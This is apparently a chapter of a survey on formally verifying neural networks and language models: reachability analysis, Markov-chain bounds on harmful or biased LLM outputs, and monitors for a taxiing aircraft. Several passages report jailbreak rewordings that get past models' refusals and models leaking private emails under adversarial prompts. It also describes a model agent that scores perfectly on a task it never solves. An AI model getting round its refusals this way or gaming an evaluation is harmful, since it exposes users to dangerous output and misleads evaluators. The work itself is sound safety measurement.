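The set of reachable states sometimes stops growing. If the bracket counter has a cap of 3 and reads numbers between −1 and 1, its count stays between 0 and 3. This range is an inductive invariant that doesn't depend on time, so it holds for runs of any length. Without the cap, the counter's range grows at every step.

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues look for such invariants in networks that perform a task from a psychology experiment, in which a subject watches moving dots and then reports whether they drifted left or right. The network runs for 110 steps in three phases, and its inputs stay in the same range within each phase. Once the hidden states lie in a region that the network maps into itself, they stay there for the rest of the phase. One property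 they check is that the network answers correctly whenever every sample of the motion is strong enough. Another concerns whether a single strong sample can outweigh all the others.

Zhang and colleagues propagate polytopes exactly for some steps, then approximate, and refine the approximation when it produces a false alarm. They rely on the task needing only networks with few neurons, and they trained those networks to be easy to verify.

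Hosseini and colleagues go further and accept any LTL formula, with or without a time limit. They combine three procedures, each of which can settle only certain claims:

| Procedure | "Always p" | "Eventually p" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple paths: check all runs up to $k$ steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso search: find a run that returns to an earlier state | can't settle | can refute |
| Inductive invariant: find a set of states that no run leaves | can prove | can refute |

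A path of limited length can refute "always $p$" by reaching a state where $p$ is false, and an invariant in which $p$ is true throughout proves it. "Eventually $p$" holds if every run reaches $p$ within $k$ steps. It fails if $p$ is false along an entire lasso, which is a run that leads into a loop, because the system can repeat the loop forever. An invariant in which $p$ is false throughout also refutes "eventually $p$". Any of the procedures may end with "unknown".

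The lasso search as printed is unsound. It reports a loop if the set of states reachable at one step overlaps the set reachable at an earlier step, but two different runs can pass through the same state at different times. Suppose the bracket counter starts at either 1 or 2 and reads only closing brackets. The nonzero counts are {1, 2} at the start and {1} after one step. These overlap, so the algorithm would report that some run never reaches zero, although every run does so within two steps. To be sound, the search must require a single run to return to one of its own earlier states, which an MILP can express.

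Running times varied widely in the experiments. In one test, a network had to keep a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, the tool found an invariant within 12 seconds for each of four limits on the pole's angle. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, it proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two looser ones, even though a proof of the tightest limit also covers the looser ones.

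In another test, a network had to eventually swing a pendulum upright. The checks took 32 to 183 seconds for 10 units and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for 20 units. With two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks timed out. The pendulum can start anywhere in a range of positions, so a violation the lasso search reports is reliable only if the program closes the gap described above.

Some "unknown" answers are unavoidable, because the undecidability described in the fourth section also applies to agents. Hosseini and colleagues prove this for the unbounded problem using an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next observation. In such a loop, a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine. An algorithm that could always decide whether the network's first output eventually exceeds a threshold could therefore solve the halting problem.

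### How much of the output complies?

A property may fail for only a few inputs, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liang, Liu and colleagues therefore ask whether all outputs comply and, if not, what proportion do. They write the conditions on the inputs and outputs in a version of LTL for finite sequences. In this logic, $x$ stands for the current vector and X$x$ for the next one, so "the input never falls" becomes X$x \geq x$ at every step except the last.

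The proportion isn't the share of inputs that comply. With $f$ for the network, $A$ for the permitted input sequences and $B$ for the acceptable output sequences, it is

$$\frac{\text{vol}(f(A) \cap B)}{\text{vol}(f(A))},$$

where "vol" is the volume of a region. For example, let one ReLU unit read a number between −1 and 1, and require its output to be at least 0.5. A quarter of the inputs comply. But the possible outputs range from 0 to 1, and half of that range complies, so the formula gives 50%. It counts the value 0 as a single point, although half of all inputs lead to it. An analyst who wants to know how often a network will fail needs the share of inputs, weighted by how likely each input is.

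Liang and colleagues answer the first question by propagating polyhedra through the network and simplifying those with too many corners. For the second, they draw random points around the output region and work backwards through the network to check whether a permitted input could produce each one. They use Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many points to draw.

Their five networks have random weights and at most 34 hidden units, and take sequences of three to six vectors as input. For one network, they checked whether every sequence that never falls is assigned to the second of two classes. This was false, with a proportion of 17.4%. For another, they proved that a sequence whose second value is at least its first is always assigned to the second class. Both checks took under a second. The results show that the logic works, but the percentages don't apply to trained networks because the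 weights are random.

Liang and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic as future work. They assume exact numbers, so their proofs may not hold for a program that rounds, such as the 32-bit bracket counter.

### The distance to language models

The table compares the largest networks in the main experiments:

| Method | Complete for a fixed number of steps? | Largest network | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
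| Unrolling (Akintunde and colleagues) | yes | 16 recurrent units | 8 steps |
| Recursive encoding with bounds (Hosseini and colleagues) | yes | 64 recurrent units | 10 steps |
| Linear invariants (Jacoby and colleagues) | no | 8 recurrent units, about 220 neurons in total | 20 steps |
| Relaxed star sets (Tran and colleagues) | no | the same networks | 20 steps |

Alpaca-7b, the small language model in the LUNA experiments, produces 131,072 hidden numbers per token, about 2,000 times as many as the lander's network has recurrent units. A reply may run to hundreds of tokens. Since the worst-case checking time grows exponentially with the number of units and steps, faster computers alone won't make it practical to check a model this large.

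A transformer would be difficult to encode even if it were small. Its attention layers multiply numbers that the network has itself calculated, and a product of two variables isn't linear. The standard linear limits for a product $uv$, with both factors between 0 and 1, are

$$\max(0,\ u + v - 1) \leq uv \leq \min(u, v).$$

At $u = v = 0.5$ they allow any value from 0 to 0.5 for the product, which is 0.25. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. The gates of an LSTM also multiply computed values. Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work.

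Attention also relies on softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The softmax at the model's output is less of a problem because one token is more probable than another exactly when its score is higher, which is a linear condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the top token has probability above 0.9 if its score exceeds every other by more than $\ln(9 \times 49{,}999) \approx 13.0$. This condition is stricter than necessary, but a solver can check it.

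Transformers also lack a hidden state of fixed size (see the second section). An inductive invariant for a recurrent network describes one region that the state never leaves, but for a transformer it would have to describe a growing list of vectors.

The vocabulary causes a separate problem. Most of these methods work best when the inputs fill a continuous range, such as all angles up to π/64, but a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens. An exact encoding can use one binary variable for each possible token at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs a million of these variables, in addition to any needed to encode the network. The analyst could instead allow every weighted average of the tokens' vectors. This is an over-approximation, so a proof would still hold for real prompts, but a violation might depend on a vector that no token produces, such as one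 halfway between the vectors for "yes" and "no".

Finally, the analyst needs a formula to check. For a pendulum or a speaker label, the formula fits on one line, but mistakes are still easy to make. The printed formula for the pole on the cart limits the pole's angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy that part of the formula. No such formula exists for harmful text. An analyst could add a classifier's equations to the language model's, but the classifier's errors, described in the third section, would then affect what the proof shows.

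## How are large language models checked as Markov chains?

Constraint solvers can't handle the equations of a large language model, but an analyst can still run the model to get the probability of every possible next token after any text. The analyst can use these probabilities to build a Markov chain of the texts the model may write and compute how likely an unsafe one is. Each state is an exact text and each probability comes from the model, so the main source of error is the part of the chain that the analyst leaves out. LUNA also used Markov chains, but built them from clusters of internal vectors.

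### Probabilities over runs

A discrete-time Markov chain is a tuple $(S, P, s_0, AP, \lambda)$. $S$ is a finite set of states, and $s_0$ is the initial state. $P(s, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and the probabilities out of each state sum to 1. $AP$ is a set of propositions, and $\lambda$ lists those true in each state. For text generation, the states are the texts so far, as in the first section, and $P$ is the model's next-token probability.

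An LTL formula holds only if every run satisfies it. Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so under plain sampling they violate almost any rule about what they must not write. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can separate a violation that happens once in ten runs from one that happens once in a billion:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P_{\leq 0.01}[F\ \text{unsafe}]$ | the chain reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.01 |
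| $P_{\geq 0.99}[G\ \text{safe}]$ | with probability at least 0.99, every state of the run is safe |
| $P_{=?}[F\ \text{unsafe}]$ | a query for the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state |

Suppose a small model writes three brackets. If no bracket is open, it writes "(" with probability 0.9 and ")" with probability 0.1. Otherwise it writes each with probability 0.5. A closing bracket with none open is an error. The analyst starts with the longest texts and works back to the empty one:

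| Text so far | Next is "(" | Next is ")" | Probability of an error from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| "()" | 0.9 | 0.1 (error) | 0.1 |
| "((" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "(" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| (empty) | 0.9 | 0.1 (error) | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 |

The answer to $P_{=?}[F\ \text{error}]$ is therefore 0.145, so the formula $P_{\leq 0.1}[F\ \text{error}]$ is false. Spieker and colleagues point out that one backward pass of this kind gives the exact result for any such chain, because each transition makes the text longer and the chain therefore has no loops.

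### Following only the likeliest tokens

With a real vocabulary, the full tree is far too large to check. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, therefore follow only the most likely tokens. At each text, their tool LLMChecker takes tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold α or until it has taken $k$ of them. The remaining probability goes to a "rest" state, where that branch ends.

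With α = 0.9 and $k = 3$, if the top three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.08, the tool keeps all three, which sum to 0.93. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it also stops after three tokens, although their probabilities sum to only 0.7.

With at most $k$ tokens per step and $L$ steps, the number of texts in the tree is at most

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^L = \frac{k^{L+1} - 1}{k - 1}.$$

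For three tokens per step over ten steps, this is 88,573 states, plus up to 29,524 rest states. Real trees can be much smaller because one or two tokens are often enough to reach α. With these limits and α = 0.6, Gross and colleagues needed 3,906 states for Gemma-2B and 20,953 for Llama-2-7b.

Small trees are useful only if a few tokens hold most of the probability. Gross and colleagues checked this on 153 user-written prompts. For the Gemma models, the three most likely tokens held over 90% of the probability on average, while Llama needed more tokens to reach the same share.

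*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the effective number of choices per token, defined as the exponential of the average entropy. A model that chooses evenly among four tokens scores 4. Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The number usually fell further as the answer went on. Over ten tokens, 12 choices per token amount to about 62 billion texts, and 1.2 choices to about six.

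However, this measure describes typical outputs. Yang and colleagues also dropped the least likely tokens before calculating the entropy, and in a model that has learned to refuse, harmful answers may well begin with such tokens.

### How much the tree can miss

Let $m_t$ be the probability that a run is still inside the tree after $t$ steps. At the start, $m_0 = 1$. If the tree keeps at least a share α of the probability at every text, then $m_{t+1} \geq \alpha\, m_t$, and so

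$$m_L \geq \alpha^L.$$

The runs that left the tree have a total probability of at most $1 - \alpha^L$. Possibly none of them is unsafe, and possibly all of them are. If $p_{\text{tree}}$ is the unsafe probability inside the tree, the model's true unsafe probability $p$ therefore satisfies

$$p_{\text{tree}} \leq p \leq p_{\text{tree}} + (1 - \alpha^L).$$

With α = 0.9 and three steps, the tree holds at least 72.9% of the probability, so it may miss up to 27.1%. If the unsafe probability inside the tree is 0.01, the true value is between 0.01 and 0.281.

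With α = 0.9, the tree for the bracket writer misses every error. It keeps only "(" whenever no bracket is open, because that token reaches 0.9 by itself. The tree's unsafe probability is therefore 0, while the true unsafe probability is 0.145, which is all of the probability that the tree cuts off. The rarer a violation is, the more likely this method is to cut it.

The formula with $\alpha^L$ fails if the cap $k$ ever stops the list before it reaches $\alpha$. A safer upper limit uses the probability of reaching a rest state, which the model checker can compute from the finished chain. This limit holds whether $\alpha$ or $k$ cuts the list, and it is at least as tight as the formula wherever the formula applies.

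This reading also requires leaving the kept probabilities unscaled. Gross and colleagues consider normalising them but decide against it, to stay close to the model's own numbers. Spieker and colleagues also leave them unscaled, as do Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, a study of harmful answers. If an analyst rescaled them to sum to 1 at each text, a tree that kept exactly 90% at each of three steps would give $0.01 / 0.729 \approx 0.014$ instead of 0.01. The true value for plain sampling could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.281, so 0.014 is neither a lower nor an upper limit.

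Rescaling is correct when the deployed system also rescales, so the analyst has to know which system people will run. Many systems sample only from the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold (top-p). *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) rescales because it analyses systems that sample from the top 40 tokens. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the bracket writer never makes an error within three steps, and a result of 0 would be exact for that system.

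### Gender, copyright and sentiment in short texts

Gross and colleagues tested LLMChecker on six models with four short openings, at temperature 1, which leaves the models' probabilities unchanged. Simple programs and pretrained classifiers scored each text for gendered terms, sentiment, reading ease or similarity to a protected passage. The last column of this table adds an upper bound on the probability each tree missed, $1 - \alpha^L$, which assumes that the cap $k$ never cut the tree further.

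| Opening and event | α, k, steps | Model | Probability in the tree | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because": leans male | 0.8, 15, 5 | Mistral-7B | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| The same: leans female | 0.8, 15, 5 | Mistral-7B | 0.003 | 0.68 |
| "Lolita, light of my life,": close copy of the novel | 0.9, 5, 5 | Gemma-2B | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| The same | 0.9, 5, 5 | Gemma-7B | 0.33 | 0.74 |
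| "The exam was": clearly positive | 0.9, 5, 4 | Gemma-7B | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| The same | 0.9, 5, 4 | Llama-2-7b | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| "Our story": always easy to read | 0.6, 3, 10 | Gemma-2B | 0.016 | 1 |

Gross and colleagues conclude that four of the models lean male and that Gemma-7B reproduces the novel more readily than Gemma-2B. Both conclusions hold within the trees, but the intervals overlap, so neither comparison is certain for the models themselves. The reading-ease result provides almost no information about Gemma-2B, because a tree with α = 0.6 is guaranteed to contain only 0.6% of the probability after ten steps.

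Gross and colleagues conclude that Llama-2-7b's texts about the exam are mostly negative, but this conflicts with their reported probabilities of 0.01 for clearly positive texts and 0.003 for clearly negative ones.

A larger tree narrows the interval but takes much longer to build. For Mistral-7B, five tokens produced about 255,000 states. LLMChecker took 6.4 hours to encode them, and the model checker took another seven hours to answer a single query. In a test with only two steps, raising $k$ from 9 to 32,000 changed Gemma-2B's probability of a male-leaning text from 0.004 to 0.005, while the number of states rose from 499 to 9,637.

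### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues applied the idea to the manufacturing planner from the first section, a four-layer GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. It can receive only 7,840 different part descriptions, so they could build a separate chain for every part in the test set. They compared eight versions of the planner, trained on 1% to 70% of the parts.

Each tree uses fixed thresholds instead of α and $k$. It follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops any path whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and stops after 20 tokens. The dropped probability goes to separate end states for unlikely continuations, invalid formats and texts that are too long. The total probability in these end states is the amount the tree missed, so a worst-case formula is unnecessary.

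The version trained on 15% of the parts produced the correct plan for every test part under greedy decoding. But on average, only 90.7% of its probability was on complete, well-formed plans in the tree. The other 9.3% was on continuations that the tree left out because they were too unlikely.

For the version trained on 15% of the parts, 9.3% is an upper bound on the average probability of a wrongly ordered plan, which could be as low as 0. Spieker and colleagues found no such plan among the paths that the trees kept in any version trained on at least 10% of the parts. They did find some in the version trained on 1%, which had a test accuracy of only 47.8%, but these plans made up just 0.3% of the kept probability. The chain therefore gives a bound that perfect test accuracy does not, without showing that the planner ever breaks the ordering rule.

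When a violation exists, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable violating run in the chain. Spieker and colleagues give each transition the length $-\log p$, so that adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities. For one part, the most probable violating run in the 1% version began with grinding, which belongs at the end, after the operations that shape the part. This run had a probability of 0.0035, and greedy decoding would never have produced it.

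They also refined the trees by repeatedly expanding the five cuts that lost the most probability. For the 15% version, five rounds reduced the median unresolved probability from 9.0% to 6.7%. For the 1% version, it fell only from 92.9% to 91.9%, because the model had spread its probability over very many unlikely plans. Even in the 70% version, about 1.9% stayed unresolved at much lower thresholds. Spieker and colleagues attribute this to valid alternative plans, but they never expanded those paths, so their results can't confirm it.

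The second test used a model with about 2,700 tokens that writes molecules as strings of symbols. A chemistry program checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule. For 90 of the 200 prompts, the tree contained at least one valid molecule. In these trees, finished strings accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average and valid molecules for 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability of finished strings was on impossible molecules. The remaining three quarters of the total probability was unresolved, so the true average for valid molecules could be anywhere from 8.4% to 83.6%.

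### Harmful continuations behind a refusal

Kapoor and colleagues used the α-k bound to measure how much harmful text a refusal can hide. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They set α to 0.99 and $k$ to 2 and followed each answer for eight tokens, which produced at most 256 texts per request. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each text was harmful.

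Under greedy decoding, none of the four models gave a harmful answer. The trees showed large differences between them:

| Model | Harmful answers, greedy | Harmful probability in the tree | The same, for the worst of 18 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

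The rewordings are known ways of getting around refusals. Mistral-7B does worst on the plain requests, but both Qwen models do worse than it on the reworded ones. A low score on a plain request is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds to a determined user.

To test whether the scores predict real behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues used all 18 rewordings of 30 of the requests, which gave 540 prompts per model. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and had a different model judge them. Prompts with a higher harmful probability in the tree tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The scores are useful for ranking prompts, but they may not accurately estimate how often a model will answer harmfully.

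The cap of two tokens is one reason to be careful with the absolute numbers. If the top two tokens held at least 99% of the probability at every step, the trees would contain at least 92% of it after eight steps. Kapoor and colleagues note that this guarantee fails whenever the two tokens hold less. We can't tell how far the true values for Qwen and Llama lie above 0.004 and 0.002 without knowing the probability in the rest states.

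The short length may bias the scores in the other direction. In eight tokens a model can do little more than begin to refuse or comply. An answer that starts by agreeing may still turn into a refusal, so a "harmful" beginning is not necessarily a bad prefix as the third section defines it. The judge's errors also affect the scores, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that the numbers depend on the exact version of the judge.

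### What a tree adds to repeated sampling

Repeatedly sampling a model's complete answers also reveals harmful answers to requests it has refused. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their refusals. They compared the greedy answer to each request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

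| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tree has the advantage of never running the model on the same text twice. Kapoor and colleagues' trees need at most 255 runs of the model per prompt, one for each text that they extend. The same number of runs would produce about 31 random texts of eight tokens, which would have about a 94% chance of missing an event whose probability is 0.002. The limits from a tree also hold with certainty, whereas those from a sample hold only at some level of confidence.

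In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) present a tool that always extends the most probable unfinished text. They prove that no other order resolves all texts above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and called a prompt "risky" if the model had more than a 10% chance of violating a rule. For toxic text, the tool proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many.

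The comparison used an unusual sampling method that adds up the exact probabilities of the different texts it has drawn and treats everything else as unknown, so its bounds stay wide when a model's answers are all different. Ordinary sampling avoids this weakness because it estimates the rate from the share of violations. For Gemma-3-12B, the tree used about 595 runs per prompt and placed the probability of a non-toxic text between 3% and 32% on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, ordinary sampling would need about 90 complete answers, or 2,900 runs, for an interval of that width at 95% confidence. The tree needs fewer runs here, but the number it needs rises much faster as the texts get longer.

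Trees are most useful when violations are extremely rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that any part of the tree gives a valid lower limit, however the analyst chose it. The method computes a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates harmful from harmless answers, then extends the texts whose vectors point toward the harmful side. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer violations, but the limit stays valid.

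For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, a search of 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of harmful output was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$, using a list of forbidden words to classify output as harmful. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful output and gave a range of 0 to about 5% for this probability. The search raised the lower bound slightly but left the upper bound unchanged, so it proved that the model can produce harmful output without proving that such output is rare.

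Importance sampling, described in the fifth section, gives an estimate without a proof, but it covers complete answers. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and reweight the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain sampling, and estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

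Each chain describes one model with one set of decoding settings. The most important setting is usually the temperature $T$, which changes a token's probability from $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and one above 1 evens out the differences. For the bracket writer, this greatly changes the probability of an error within three steps:

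| Setting | Probability of ")" when none is open | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.25 | 0.344 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

For at least 97% of the parts, two of Spieker and colleagues' better-trained planners had a proven probability of at least 90% of producing a correctly ordered plan at temperatures up to 1. The share of parts reaching that probability fell sharply at temperature 1.3. Some randomness helped the version trained on 1% of the parts. At temperature 0.5, ten samples per part were almost certain to include a correctly ordered plan, which a program could then pick out.

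Results for harmful answers are less uniform. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that models with one safety method gave more harmful answers at higher temperatures and with wider top-p and top-k settings, and that temperature had the largest effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found the lowest share of fully harmful answers at temperature 1, the highest setting in the experiment, and suggested that the models' answers may simply have become less coherent.

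Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, with four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the same tokens, 5% to 12% of the prompts got different verdicts with different seeds. Larsen attributes this to inconsistent judging and to small rounding differences on graphics processors. Rounding differences would also affect a Markov chain, because its "exact" probabilities come from one run of the model and may differ slightly in the next.

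Lower bounds on the probability of harmful output are hard to compare across temperature settings. For the request to Llama 3.2 3B, Nazeri and colleagues proved that this probability was at least $4 \times 10^{-19}$ at temperature 0.2 and $6 \times 10^{-7}$ at 0.8. For another request, the bound was about 70 times lower at temperature 1 than at 0.4. The model may have been safer at the higher temperature, or the search may have found a smaller share of the harmful texts.

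### Longer answers and more prompts

The guaranteed share of probability that a tree holds shrinks exponentially with text length. With α = 0.99, it is 92% after eight tokens but only 0.7% after 500. To guarantee 90% after 500 tokens, the tree would have to keep about 99.98% at every step, which would make the number of texts unmanageable. Gross and colleagues stopped after at most 10 tokens, Spieker and colleagues after 20, and Wadhwa and colleagues after 16 or 32.

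Longer texts can be checked if the model gives a few of them much higher probability than the rest, as it does with passages it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues search for near-copies of training text by keeping only the most probable partial texts at each step. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing the original exactly, although its greedy output differed slightly. The chance of producing either the original or one of two near-copies was at least 35.8%. Each search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 samples.

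For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and build a tree only for the answer. In programming tasks where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. The tree makes the result for each answer certain, but the percentages depend on which reasoning texts they sampled.

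Each tree also covers only one prompt. Spieker and colleagues could cover all the parts in their test set, but nobody can list everything a user might type into a chatbot. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase.

Wadhwa and colleagues address this by drawing 300 prompts at random from a defined collection, building a tree for each, and calculating a confidence interval for the share of prompts that are risky. In a test with adversarial instructions, they showed with 95% confidence that each of the five models had more than a 10% chance of revealing a private email address on at least 42% of the prompts. This result applies only to that collection, and attackers can write prompts that aren't in it.

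## What changes when the network is one part of a larger system?

A tree of texts covers only one prompt, and someone still has to judge which texts are harmful. Both problems are smaller when the network's output controls a machine, because the analyst can then study the network and its surroundings as one system. Each state of this joint system records facts such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel. The analyst can tell whether the fuel is empty by checking one number, without a classifier. Many different texts also lead to the same action, so the joint system can have far fewer states than the tree.

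The joint system is a parallel composition, as with the monitors in the third section. The constraint solvers in the seventh section checked such systems, but only for small recurrent networks. For larger networks, analysts avoid the equations altogether.

### A requirement for any network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

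Encoding TaxiNet's equations would not be enough to verify this system, because the analyst would also need a formula for the images that the camera produces in every kind of weather and light. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore split the system in two. $M_1$ is an LTS of the controller and the plane's motion, and $M_2$ is the camera and the network. They then calculate an assumption $A$ about the network's reports such that

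$$M_2 \models A \quad \text{exactly when} \quad M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies", $\parallel$ is parallel composition and $P$ is the safety property. This is the weakest assumption that works, because it rules out only those networks that would make the system unsafe. The algorithm builds it from $M_1$ alone:

1. Allow the network to report anything at every step, however wrong, and mark each state that breaks a safety rule as an error.
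2. Also mark any state that can lead to an error before the network's next report, since no report can prevent it.
3. Hide the labels that the assumption should not mention, and make the result deterministic by grouping states that the remaining labels can't distinguish. A group is an error if any state in it is.
4. Remove the errors. The assumption permits the sequences of reports that remain, along with any that $M_1$ never uses.

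In the coarsest version, the plane is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right. The network therefore has nine possible reports, and the controller gives each of its three commands in response to three of them. If the plane is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, every report is safe, because one wrong turn doesn't take it off the taxiway. If it is on the right and pointing right, only the three reports that make it turn left are safe. One of these wrongly places the plane in the centre, so the assumption allows errors that don't affect safety.

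This version of $M_1$ has 99 states, and its assumption has seven. Using 101 positions instead of three, Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a 301-state assumption from 92,709 states in 82 seconds.

The proof covers all behaviour of the modelled plane if the network meets the assumption. It doesn't show that TaxiNet meets the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider proving that infeasible. A developer can run the network on a sequence of images and check whether the assumption permits its outputs, but passing this test doesn't show that the network meets the assumption on other images.

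### Enforcing the assumption during operation

The assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor that aborts the run as soon as the network produces a forbidden output. The monitor can't observe the plane's true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a version of the assumption that depends only on the network's outputs. Such a version can be stricter than one that also uses the true position, and for some systems it would forbid every output.

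To find out how often the monitor would abort, they estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and built a Markov chain of the whole system. They used the model checker PRISM to confirm that the monitored plane never breaks either rule. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks tested.

Their published error rates show how this happens. When the plane is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the network's report makes it turn right with probability 0.294. It is then on the right and pointing right, where the network reports "centre" with probability 0.398 and "right" with probability 0.602. For the direction, it reports "right" with probability 0.516 and "straight" with probability 0.377. The probability of one of the three safe reports is

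$$0.398 \times 0.516 + 0.602 \times (0.516 + 0.377) \approx 0.743,$$

so the monitor aborts with probability 0.257. This one sequence of errors ends about 7.6% of runs at the second report. The chain also treats an abort as the end of the run, whereas a real plane would still have to stop without leaving the taxiway.

The proof depends even more on how the plane moves. In the model, the plane starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and direction that the plane can reach, so the monitor can track the true position from the commands alone. If real planes moved this predictably, the controller could also track position this way and wouldn't need a camera. But a real plane may drift in the wind or slip on a wet surface. The monitor would then track the wrong position and might permit an unsafe report.

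### Querying a language model in each reachable state

If the network is a language model that selects actions, the analyst can put it into the joint system by running it. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, who also developed LLMChecker, do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025). They describe the surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it gives the probabilities of the next state. The agent's action is

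$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s))),$$

where $I$ writes the state as a prompt, $f$ is the language model and $O$ extracts an action from its answer. The function $\pi$ is the agent's policy.

The tool starts in the initial state, queries the model for an action, and adds every state the action may lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is an ordinary Markov chain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, a query that PCTL can express.

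Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks, in which a taxi must not run out of fuel, a walker on a frozen lake must not fall through a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The last row of the table is a baseline, a separate network trained on each task by trial and error.

| Agent | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
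| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained baseline | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

These models are much weaker than current ones, so the experiment is mainly a test of the method. The largest finished chain for a language model had only 691 states. Running the model was the slowest part, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake.

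Mistral got a perfect score on the lake without solving the task. The lake is a four-by-four grid, and the walker has to cover at least seven cells to get from one corner to the opposite one. Mistral's chain has only four states, so the walker can never arrive. An agent that always answered "up" would produce the chain's four states and ten transitions, because it would slide back and forth along the top row forever.

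DeepSeek-R1's result of zero in the taxi task also depends partly on components other than the model. Two of its answers contained no valid action, and the tool substitutes a default in such cases. The result therefore applies to the prompt, model and parser together, and changing any of them creates a new policy to check.

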